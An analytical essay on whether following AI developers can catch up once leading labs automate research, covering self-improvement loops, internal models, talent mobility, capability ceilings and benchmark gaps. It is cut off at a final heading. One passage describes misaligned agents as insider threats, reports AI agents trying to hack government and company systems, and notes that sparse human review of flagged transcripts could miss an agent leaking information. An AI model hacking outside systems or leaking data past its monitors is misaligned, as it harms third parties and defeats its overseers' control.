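Chinese developers are trying to build their own self-improvement loops. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). In September, researchers from Chinese universities and technology companies set out a five-stage path to AI that improves without human help (CNA, 2026, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI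 to improve*). Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, called recursive self-improvement a critical route to human-level AI but warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*).

These are statements of intent, but MiniMax has published some measurements in its announcement of the model M2.7. A researcher on its reinforcement learning team discusses an idea with an AI agent, which reviews earlier work, prepares the data and launches the experiment. The agent then monitors the run, reads the logs, fixes bugs and analyses the results, and people step in for the critical decisions. MiniMax estimates that M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of this workflow. That figure isn't comparable to the 26% of research that Claude "led" at Anthropic in August, because MiniMax counts the parts of one team's process that the agent handles, while Anthropic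 counts work that Claude completes with only high-level supervision.

MiniMax also had M2.7 improve the software around a model that writes code. For more than 100 rounds, with no human help, M2.7 studied failures, changed the software, ran the tests, and kept or undid each change. Results on the company's internal tests improved by 30%. Some of that gain may not carry over to other work, because M2.7 chose changes by their test scores, and some of the changes were just better settings for how the model picks its words.

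The most useful comparison comes from 22 machine learning competitions, each small enough to run on one graphics chip. MiniMax's M2.7 had three attempts of 24 hours each and won medals in 66.6% of the competitions on average, the same share as Google's Gemini 3.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 won medals in 71.2% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in 75.7%. So on short, well-defined research tasks, a follower's own model was not far behind the best models then on sale. MiniMax has released M2.7's weights, so other followers can use it for such tasks too. The competitions don't test whether a model can plan a month of research or choose a good problem, and a leader's model could be much further ahead there.

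Other projects have automated narrower pieces of the work. TMTPost's *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？* reports that ForgeKernel, an agent from the Chinese company ModelBest, rewrote a core routine in DeepSeek's software and made it 9.8% faster, with no human involved and without consulting DeepSeek's version. The target came from DeepSeek's open-source code, so the agent had a public standard to beat. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly studies earlier work, designs an experiment, runs it and analyses the result. It found improvements in model design, training data and training algorithms.

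Leiphone's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* (2026), a survey of Chinese self-improvement projects, concludes that no company there dares let AI alter a model's parameters directly, but all let it alter "the machine that builds AI". Wang Lingyi (2026), in *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* ("Recursive self-improvement: how far has AI got?"), found a similar pattern in research more widely, with most of the solid results coming from AI that improves the programs, tools and stored notes around an unchanged model. In one project, ELITE, such changes raised the share of difficult programming tasks solved from 60.0% to 85.6%.

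Anyone with access to a model, including a follower, can make changes of this kind. A follower that builds better software around a released model might get more research out of it than its maker did at the time of release. The leader can do the same with its internal model, so this helps a follower catch up only if the follower does it better or the methods spread.

Direct changes to parameters have produced less. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion parameters edited itself over eight rounds. It improved in every round and ended 6.6 percentage points better on mathematics problems it hadn't seen. Smaller models didn't improve or got worse. Wang also cites a study in which checking the proposed improvements took 75% to 94% of the total cost. A follower can therefore download a capable research agent for free and still lack the compute to test its ideas.

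MiniMax has run into this shortage. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model only 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the main constraint. He did so even though, by his account, M4 had become 55 times as efficient overall in two months, after the team redesigned everything from the model to the way it used hardware. It is unclear what "overall efficiency" covers.

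### How far ahead are the internal models?

How much followers lose by relying on released models depends on how much better the leader's internal model is at research, and on how long it stays ahead of the released ones. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, and described it as one of many exploratory models that it trains without intending to release them. Staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, for long tasks done by AI agents and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

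Model 2 was only a little ahead of Mythos 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about a month of progress. If each point makes researchers 4% to 9% more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, Model 2 made Anthropic's researchers about 6% to 14% more productive than Mythos 5 would have. The two versions of the index aren't directly comparable, so this estimate is rough.

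Anthropic also tests how well a model could stand in for its researchers, and those results suggest a bigger difference. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may have built it for internal work and neglected general skills. But Mythos Preview, which is older and less capable than Mythos 5, scored 54.8% on the researcher test, so differences of a few points on that test probably mean little.

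Companies have so far released models weeks or months after their own researchers began using them. AI use by OpenAI's researchers rose steeply from late July 2026, and Willison guesses that this was when they got GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. That would give them a head start of five or six weeks. Cloutier and colleagues estimated a delay of 114 days for Mythos and Fable. At the current pace, a month or two of exclusive use gives a leader only a small advantage, though followers also start with older software and, often, fewer chips.

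By November the difference may have been much larger. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, and her sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Her sources gave no measurements, and a model that is very good at mathematics may not be as good at AI research. If the internal models were ten points ahead on the index, the same rule of thumb would make the leader's researchers about 1.5 to 2.4 times as productive as people using the public models.

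The companies were holding these models back because they couldn't make them safe enough to release, and some employees wanted to stop releasing frontier models altogether. Whatever the motive, followers are worse off if the leader keeps using the models in its own research. But when a company slows its own training, followers have time to catch up. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

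Qi concluded in December that China needs its own complete research loop, because it can't count on American models to help build Chinese ones. His advice would matter most if American companies stopped releasing their best models. The withheld ratio would then grow every month, and followers would have to rely on open-weight models and whatever they could build themselves. But one company can't bring this about alone, because as long as either Anthropic or OpenAI keeps selling a model close to its best, followers can use that model for research, and the other company gains little by withholding its own.

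## Does replacing human researchers stop knowledge from spreading?

A follower can also learn from the leader by hiring someone who helped build its models. Companies have learned each other's methods this way for centuries, because skilled people know many things that nobody has written down. A company that automated its research would need far fewer of these people, so it might both speed up its research and stop rivals from learning this way.

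### What Samuel Slater knew

In the 1770s Richard Arkwright and his partners built water-powered cotton-spinning mills in England. Parliament banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of people who could operate it. Americans tried to build the machines anyway. According to EBSCO's *Slater's Spinning Mill*, two brothers from Scotland had made a spinning frame of Arkwright's design in Massachusetts by 1786. It was displayed as a teaching model. Most of these early American machines never did productive work.

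Moses Brown, a rich merchant in Rhode Island, did no better. His frame, built on the instructions of two Scotsmen, worked badly. According to City Journal, the Scotsmen had observed Arkwright's system but had never run a mill. Brown had money and water power, but he wrote that he was "destitute of a person acquainted with water-frame spinning", in a letter quoted in Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*.

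Brown was writing to Samuel Slater, who had spent six years in the mills of Arkwright's former partner, first as an apprentice and then as an overseer. In 1789 Slater memorized the designs and sailed to New York disguised as a farmer. He looked at Brown's machines, refused to work with them and built new ones. The mill started up on 20 December 1790, less than a year after Slater reached Rhode Island. Arkwright's mill at Cromford was producing yarn by 1773, so the Americans were about 17 years behind.

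Workers who trained under Slater spread the industry, and by about 1810 the United States had 61 cotton mills, according to the National Park Service's *Lowell, Story of an Industrial City*. But Slater could bring only what he had learned before he left Britain. Klein writes on History.com that American textiles still lagged behind Britain's more than two decades later. By then Britain had the power loom, which Americans got from another traveller, Francis Cabot Lowell, after he visited British factories.

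The ban on emigration was difficult to enforce. Using British government records, Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) showed that the restrictions on people and machines became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. Still, Slater is famous because he succeeded, and we can't infer from one success how much know-how usually travels this way.

### How much do companies learn by hiring?

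Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked company research managers in 130 American industries to rate seven ways of learning about a rival's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Doing their own research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
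| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Hiring ranks fifth for processes and fourth for products. These rankings are based on average opinions from the 1980s, and industries differed widely, with some rating hiring below 3 and others above 5. A training method is a process that outsiders can't easily take apart, so AI may be one of the fields where people matter more.

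Patent citations offer a way to measure how much a company uses a new recruit's earlier ideas. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) counted how often companies cited an inventor's old patents before and after hiring them, and compared these counts with citations to similar patents by inventors who hadn't moved. After hiring an inventor, a company cited that person's earlier patents about three times as often as before. Some of the increase may have happened anyway, because companies hire in fields they already plan to enter.

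Almost half of the increase came from the recruit continuing to build on their own earlier ideas. People who had never worked with the recruit accounted for only about a third of it. Singh and Agrawal expected the recruit's share to fall as colleagues learned the recruit's ideas, but it stayed high for years. So a company that hires a researcher can use what that person knows, but the rest of the company may learn surprisingly little of it.

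Economists have also tested the importance of mobility by comparing American states that changed how strictly they enforce non-compete agreements with states that didn't. These agreements are contracts that stop employees from joining or starting a rival company, and the changes in enforcement usually came through court rulings. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that a tightening of average size reduced a state's patents by 16% to 18%, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, studied 26 changes and found a 13% fall in the number of patents.

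Reinmuth and Rockall expect a 22% drop in job changes by inventors, but Johnson and colleagues found a drop of only 3.5%. Economists usually detect a job change when an inventor's new patent names a different employer, so they miss some changes when patenting falls. Johnson and colleagues corrected for this; without the correction, their estimate would have been about 11%.

A 3.5% drop in moves seems too small to cause a 16% drop in patents by itself. Johnson and colleagues estimate that strict rules also reduced the number of new businesses in innovative industries, although Reinmuth and Rockall found no clear effect on new companies. If patents fell mainly because knowledge spread less, patents that build on other companies' work should have fallen most. They did fall more, but over ten years the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that restricting mobility hurts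 innovation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so by keeping ideas from spreading.

Two other studies give people a larger role. Breschi and Lissoni (2009), in *Mobility of skilled workers and coinvention networks*, examined why inventors in drugs, biotechnology and organic chemistry tend to build on work done nearby. Distance mattered much less once they accounted for inventors who had changed companies and the networks of co-inventors around them. Akerman and Holzheu (2025), in *The Role of Workers in Knowledge Diffusion Across Firms*, attribute over 44% of the growth in average company productivity in Sweden to workers changing jobs. That estimate comes from an economic model of the national workforce, and it is a share of productivity growth, not of everything companies learn from each other.

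### People who moved between AI companies

The people who build leading AI models form a small, closely connected group. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the ideas behind nearly every important frontier model through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from the research group Google Brain. The paper describes researchers' moves between companies as a way knowledge spreads, and in several cases as a cause of major changes in the industry.

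Anthropic is the clearest example of staff taking a leading company's know-how elsewhere. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. By September 2026 the two companies' best models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The founders also brought their reputations, which helped them raise money for the chips they needed to use their technical knowledge.

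A follower can come within a year of the leader without hiring the leader's staff, at least while it can read published research and study released models. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of computer weather forecasting that compares it with AI, describes DeepSeek's researchers as entirely domestic, many with no academic experience abroad. Yet by Amodei's estimate, DeepSeek's V3 model was only 7 to 10 months behind comparable American ones. DeepSeek has not caught up as Anthropic did, but it has also had far fewer chips, so we can't tell how much it was held back by not having the leader's former staff.

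Meta tried to buy the know-how it lacked. In 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed many users, it invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta evidently thought a few people could save it much trial and error.

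Meta's results can't show how much its new hires helped, because Meta was also buying hardware and had about a million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Larger studies of AI hiring don't settle the question either. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) follows about 1.2 million American AI workers from 2010 to 2023, most of whom never worked on frontier models. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) tests whether a company's position in the hiring network helps predict its later performance, but a company can do well without its models catching up with the leader's. The evidence on lag therefore still comes mainly from a few cases like Meta's.

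### How automation could close the route

Replacing human researchers with AI agents removes two ways that knowledge spreads between companies, because AI agents don't change jobs or talk with friends at other companies. A human researcher can resign to accept a $100 million bonus from a rival, and a company in California can't prevent this with a non-compete agreement because the state doesn't enforce them.

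These agents already do much of the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday, so about 85% of the working time came from agents, which a rival couldn't hire. The agents' share of the know-how is probably smaller, since people still choose the direction of the research.

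Automation also changes what the remaining people learn. An engineer who spends a year getting a training method to work finds out which settings matter and which promising ideas fail. One who asks agents to do it may see only a summary of the version that worked. A rival that hires that person may get someone like Brown's two Scotsmen, who had seen the system working but couldn't build it. A company that stops hiring junior researchers also stops training the people who would later leave, as Slater's workers did.

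The number of departures would also fall. Johnson and colleagues found that about 8% of American inventors changed jobs each year. At that rate, a company with 1,000 researchers loses someone every four or five days, while a company with 50 loses someone every three months. If automated research runs at ten times the old pace, the smaller company makes 30 months' worth of progress in those three months. Followers would hear from former insiders less often, and what those insiders knew would go out of date sooner.

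AI hasn't replaced human researchers yet, and it may not do so soon. As long as each person can get more done by directing agents, a company has a reason to hire more people, and every new employee can leave and take what they know with them.

### What could still get out

The few people left in an automated company would probably be senior researchers and executives, who know more than most employees about which lines of research have paid off and where the company plans to go next. Singh and Agrawal's results suggest that a rival would have to hire these people to benefit fully from what they know, and it could afford to pay them enormous sums. A company can watch 50 people more closely than 1,000, but losing one of the 50 would hurt it more.

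How much a rival gains depends on what it lacks. Brown already knew that water-powered spinning worked, but he needed someone with the practical skill to build the machines. A follower with good AI agents would have plenty of practical skill. If it also had the chips, its agents could write the code and run the tests, so it might gain most from a few sentences about which idea had worked. Automation could therefore make a departing researcher's practical skill less valuable and their knowledge of the company's direction more valuable. That knowledge is much easier to pass on in a conversation than practical skill is.

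An automated researcher is also a file that can be copied and stolen. A rival that stole the leader's research model could run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas hiring a person adds only one worker.

Agents also work largely through text, leaving transcripts, code and notes, whereas much of a human team's knowledge exists only in people's heads. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. No human spy could read them all, but a rival's AI could search them to learn which experiments worked and which failed. A thief with these records could take many of the details that people forget or never learn, whereas Slater could carry only what he remembered.

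The agents may leak information themselves. Pistillo and colleagues treat misaligned agents, those pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, as a kind of insider threat. AI agents have already tried to hack government websites and other companies. People read only about 50 of Anthropic's flagged transcripts a week, so they could easily miss an agent leaking information. But breaking into another company's system is different from giving a rival your training methods, and an agent has no obvious reason to leak those methods unless someone tricks it or it has aims of its own.

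The leader's secrecy also can't stop a follower from using its own AI to rediscover results. In a survey by Levin and colleagues, managers rated doing their own research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology.

Secrecy also hurts the leader. Johnson and colleagues estimate that when states enforced non-competes more strictly, publicly traded companies invested about 10% more in research but produced about 27% fewer patents. One likely reason is that strict enforcement helps companies keep their own people but makes it harder to hire people with ideas from elsewhere. A leader that relies on thousands of copies of one model may also run short of new ideas if the copies tend to produce the same ones. This might not matter much if the leader is so far ahead that outsiders have little to teach it.

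Hiring probably accounts for well under half of what followers learn in most industries, since managers rated several other methods at least as highly. It may account for more in AI, where the important methods are processes that few people know. As a rough upper case, suppose 44% of copying happens through people. This is the Swedish figure, which wasn't meant for this purpose. In Gan's model, copying closes about 11% of the gap each month. Without people it would close about 6%, and halving the gap by copying alone would take 11 months instead of 6.

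Automation could also weaken other routes, because human researchers share knowledge at conferences and with friends at other companies. If the leader also stopped publishing and kept its best models private, followers would have to rely mostly on theft and their own research.

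## Would followers catch up once progress nears a ceiling?

Even a follower that copied nothing from the leader and hired none of its staff would catch up if the leader ran out of improvements to make. Any given hardware must have a capability ceiling, a level beyond which further research yields little, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. The leader slows down first because it nears the ceiling first. Followers on the same path still have easier improvements ahead of them, so the gap closes.

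Few people dispute that growth eventually levels off. Davidson and colleagues agree, though they think AI progress may well accelerate first. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect an S-shaped curve and say nobody knows where it will start to flatten. People disagree about how far away the ceiling is and what the leader can gain before reaching it.

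### Adding a ceiling to the growth model

In the earlier example, two companies with equal compute are four months apart, and their software doubles every 18 days once AI does the research. That is a tenfold improvement every two months, so the leader is a hundredfold ahead. If software can improve only a thousandfold before it hits a hard ceiling, the leader gets there six months after automating its research. The follower automated in month four, so by then it has improved tenfold and is still a hundredfold behind. It is tenfold behind in month eight and catches up in month ten, four months after the leader stalled.

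A low ceiling also limits how large the gap can get. If software could improve only tenfold, the leader would stall in month two, before the follower had automated anything, and the gap would never get much above tenfold.

An advantage in chips remains even after both companies reach the ceiling. Suppose the leader has three times the follower's compute, roughly OpenAI's advantage over SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. The follower can run only a third as many AI researchers. If a is 0.3, it needs a little over eight months for the thousandfold improvement instead of six, and reaches the ceiling in month 12. The two companies then have equally good software, but the leader still has three times the effective compute, so it can run three times as many copies of the same model or train a better one. At 4.5 points per doubling, a threefold advantage is worth about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities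 Index. The follower can close that gap only by getting more chips.

Copying would help followers catch up sooner. In Gan's model, the gap starts to shrink once the leader moves more slowly than the follower's research and copying combined, which happens well before the leader stops. Gan's leader slows down by choice, and a follower can overtake it if the leader's pace falls below that of the follower's own research, which is about 13% of the leader's full speed in the main scenario. If a shared ceiling slows the leader instead, the follower can catch up but can't overtake it.

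Progress would probably slow gradually as it neared a real ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that r, the returns to research effort, falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when r drops below 1. If r starts at 1.2, their central guess, it reaches 1 after losing a sixth of its value, so progress speeds up for the first sixth of the doublings and slows down for the rest. If r starts at 3.6, the top of their range, progress speeds up for almost three-quarters of the doublings. They acknowledge that the assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sooner if big gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

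### How far away is the software ceiling?

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first AI that could replace a company's researchers. They measure the gap in training efficiency, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of training compute.

They start by comparing AI training with a person's learning. If the brain does about 10^15 operations a second, then thirty years of life, about a billion seconds, takes roughly 10^24 operations. They guess that training the AI would take 10^28 operations, which makes it ten thousand times less efficient than a person. Both numbers are uncertain, so they use a range from a hundred to a million times.

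Davidson and Houlden then ask how much better than a person a learner could be. A human brain gets very little data for its size, which they calculate in an appendix makes its learning 4.5 orders of magnitude less efficient. People also spend only part of the day in focused study, and evolution had to build a brain that met biological constraints. All these gains together came to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the top figure to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and they may have counted some gains twice. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) repeats the estimate with a training run ten times as large and arrives at about 12 orders of magnitude in total.

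These estimates are calculated from guesses. Davidson and Houlden warn that their results are only as good as the inputs, and they single out the distance to the ceiling as especially uncertain. Little in the record supports gains this large. The best example they found was a hundredfold improvement in the cost of training GPT-2 over three years. The low end of their range is more than a thousand times larger than even the 700-fold fall that Cunningham and colleagues report between 2019 and 2026.

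The history of ordinary algorithms suggests that progress can reach a ceiling early. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many families of algorithms over several decades. On large datasets, close to half the families had seen basically no gain in efficiency, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year. AI has so far improved like the fast group, but researchers can't know in advance how long that will last.

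Past progress may also be a poor guide to what is possible without more chips, since some methods help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few of these methods might account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. If so, the ceiling on a fixed stock of chips would be closer than the trend implies. The ceiling would also be higher for whoever has the most chips, so a leader with three times a follower's compute could keep more than a threefold advantage.

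The table shows how a leader's advantage depends on the distance to the ceiling. It uses Davidson and Houlden's equations with their central values, including an eightfold jump in speed when AI takes over the research. The follower has equal compute, copies nothing and is always four months behind. Each number is the ratio of the leader's software quality to the follower's. Software counts as twice as good if the improvement is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers.

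| Months after the leader automates | Ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away | 11 orders away | 16 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,100 | 3,700 | 4,700 |
| 8 | 57 | 680 | 3,300 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 26 | 130 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 24 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

The early numbers are much larger than the hundredfold gap in the simpler example, mainly because Davidson and Houlden assume that software, counted this way, was already doubling every three months before automation. The numbers also measure research labour, and a company with 3,700 times the labour does not do research 3,700 times as fast.

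The distance to the ceiling affects how long the advantage lasts much more than how large it is early on. The gap falls below tenfold after about 10 months with the nearest ceiling, 14 months with the middle one and 17 months with the farthest. The farthest ceiling is ten billion times further away than the nearest, but it gives the leader only seven more months of a tenfold advantage because, with r starting at 1.2, progress slows long before software gets near the ceiling.

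A higher r makes the leader's advantage larger but shorter-lived. If r started at 3.6, the leader would reach the middle ceiling in about three and a half months, before the follower had automated anything, and the follower would reach it four months later. In practice, training runs would slow both the leader and the follower. But with equal compute and a shared ceiling, these equations do not easily produce a large software gap that lasts for years.

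### When a test runs out before the technology does

A follower can appear to catch up because test scores cannot exceed 100%. Once the leader is close to that limit, its score has little room to rise, even if the leader keeps improving.

Suppose the leader always has ten times the follower's compute and is otherwise the same. Under Mertens and colleagues' equation linking compute to test scores, the leader scores 69% when the follower scores 50%, 97.7% when the follower reaches 95%, and 99.5% when the follower reaches 99%. The gap in scores falls from 19 points to half a point, even though the leader still has ten times the compute. Comparing error rates helps a little, since the leader still makes about half as many mistakes, but the comparison gets noisy when so few mistakes remain.

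Switching to a measure without an upper limit doesn't fully solve the problem. Toby Ord discusses METR's time horizon, which tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. It could rise to infinity if an AI did the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability, even though another system might solve much harder tasks with far less compute. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "Believing the current benchmark is the last one" among 14 forecasting mistakes.

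Chance can also look like catching up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* found that each point by which a developer trailed its best rival was associated with an extra gain of about 0.48 points. But a model that scores low in one category through bad luck will seem further behind than it is, and its successor will seem to have improved more than it did. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for each model's overall strength, but that wouldn't remove the effect of bad luck in a single category.

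### Ceilings on methods, software and hardware

A training method can stop producing gains well before software in general reaches its ceiling. Genewein and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. AI that learns mainly from human writing might be unable to form concepts that people don't already have. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could have reasoned its way to general relativity. Self-improvement could also stall because nobody knows how to grade work better than any human's, and without grades an AI has nothing to train on.

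Limits like these would hold back both the leader and the follower if they trained their models the same way. More compute might still help the leader, since Genewein and colleagues think a large group of AIs could go well beyond what any one of them can do.

The catch-up argument depends heavily on the follower taking the same path as the leader. Ord points out that self-improvement could stall early because of some weakness in the AI that began it, or because the system becomes too large and complicated to keep improving. He questions whether every intelligence explosion must end at the same level. If they don't, a follower with a worse starting design could stall below the leader's level and stay behind for good, while one with a better design could pass a leader that had stalled.

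Technology as a whole has a much higher ceiling than software on today's chips. Forethought estimates that current chip designs could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. New designs might reach about a million times, close to the physical minimum of energy needed to erase a bit of information. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using solar power collected on Earth. Together with software improvements, these gains total about 23 orders of magnitude, or 32 using all of the Sun's output. The energy figures are much more certain than the software estimate, because physicists know how much power the Sun gives off.

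Better chips can also raise the ceiling on software after everyone has reached it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves rapidly, slows after about a thousandfold gain, and speeds up again once AI has improved chip design and production. In the worked example, the follower caught up only four months after the leader stalled. New chips and factories take long enough to build that such a follower could match the leader's software before the next phase began.

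The leader in software might not lead in that next phase. Designing and making better chips involves companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Forethought expects a large expansion of chip production to favour countries that can build industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia. A low ceiling on software would therefore help China by stopping an American leader's software progress early and moving the race to manufacturing.

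### What a leader could keep after it stalls

The main reply is that followers may match the leader's software and still be behind overall. With a thousandfold ceiling, the leader in the worked example is at least tenfold ahead for about six months. It keeps any money, chips or political power it gains in that time, even after the follower's software draws level. Chips would matter most, because when nobody can improve the software, having more hardware is the main way to have more capable AI. If the leader began the period with the same compute as its follower and ended it with three times as much, it would have turned a temporary software lead into the lasting threefold advantage described earlier.

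Six months is a short time to do this. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that automated research could plausibly make AI far better than human experts quickly, but that it is much less certain that many such AIs could then build radically new technology within a couple of years, because a shortage of brilliant workers may not be the main constraint on most technology. Buying chips is quicker than inventing technology, though. The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that a leader that could outbid everyone for a year's output would own most of the stock. But it would have to earn or borrow the money while its advantage lasted, and many of the chips would already be promised to other buyers.

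A new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different way of building AI, could also reopen the gap. Genewein and colleagues think that hitting the current approach's ceiling would likely lead researchers to find one, though they consider it nearly impossible to predict what it would be. The leader would hit that ceiling first and could use its head start to look for a way past it with better AI than anyone else had. If it found nothing in that time, its followers would join the search with equally good software. OpenAI had about 28% of the compute used by the five largest American developers at the end of 2025. If the chance of finding the next paradigm depended only on compute, a leader with that share would have about a 28% chance of finding it first.

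## Have gaps between leading and following models widened?

If automated research is already a strong feedback loop, the capability gap between leaders and followers should have grown in 2026, when the leading companies had AI do most of their coding and a growing share of their research. The gap should also be largest in the skills that AI research uses, such as programming and running experiments, but the time lag need not have grown. If know-how still spreads as it did before, both the gap and the lag should have stayed small.

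The public record doesn't clearly favour either prediction. Most measurements up to October 2026 showed followers catching up. Then, within about six weeks, the gap between the leader and the best Chinese model grew from 3 points to 18 on a widely quoted index. More than half of that increase came from a change in the tests.

### The record since 2023

The published comparisons are between American and Chinese models, or between closed and open-weight models. The two overlap heavily because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

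Cloutier and colleagues, who work at the research firm SemiAnalysis, chose a different set of benchmarks for each of their three eras. They timed how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era. Epoch AI puts every model on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also uses a single scale, which CAISI (2026) describes. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best fit the results under this rule:

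chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI defines a model's ability as the difficulty level at which it solves half the tasks. It then finds when an American model first reached the ability that a Chinese model has now.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines about ten tests into an Intelligence Index. Other sources publish percentages, including Stanford University's AI Index, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

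| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | SemiAnalysis, first era | Open-weight models pass GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 17 months |
| May 2025 | SemiAnalysis, second era | Open-weight models match o1-preview after 8.5 months |
| April 2026 | SemiAnalysis, third era | Open-weight models pass Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months |
| From January 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models 4 months and 8 points behind on average |
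| March 2026 | Stanford AI Index | Chinese models 2.7% behind |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 about 8 months behind |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese models 6% behind, down from 9% in May |
| Mid-June 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Best open-weight models 16 points behind |
| Mid-July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 3 points behind |
| Early October 2026 | China Daily | Chinese models about 3% behind |
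| Late October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, old tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro 3 points behind |
| 27 October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, new tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 points behind |
| Early December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, new tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro 18 points behind |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one test of web design code when it came out in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

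How much catch-up times shrink in the SemiAnalysis figures depends on which model starts each era. Cloutier and colleagues start the third era with Claude Opus 4.5 because users found it the most reliable. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third instead of by half. By the time followers caught up with a model, it was also no longer the best, because OpenAI and Anthropic had usually released several newer ones. They released a new model every 51 days on average in the third era.

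Epoch AI's scores for individual models give the distance to the newest ones:

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | o3, 147.3 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version), 142.2 | 5.1 |
| End of July 2025 | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3-235B, 145.8 | 1.6 |
| End of December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 7.7 |
| End of April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 |

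On this scale the gap grew in the second half of 2025, then held steady over the next four months as both countries' models gained about 5 points. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the low figure for July could be mostly due to chance.

The lag is ambiguous too. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, it had passed GPT-5, which was more than eight months old, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old, so its lag was between five and eight months. That is longer than Epoch AI's four-month average for open-weight models. CAISI's estimate and the longer-run average for Chinese models that Qi takes from Epoch AI, about seven months, fit better.

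### From fourth place to twelfth

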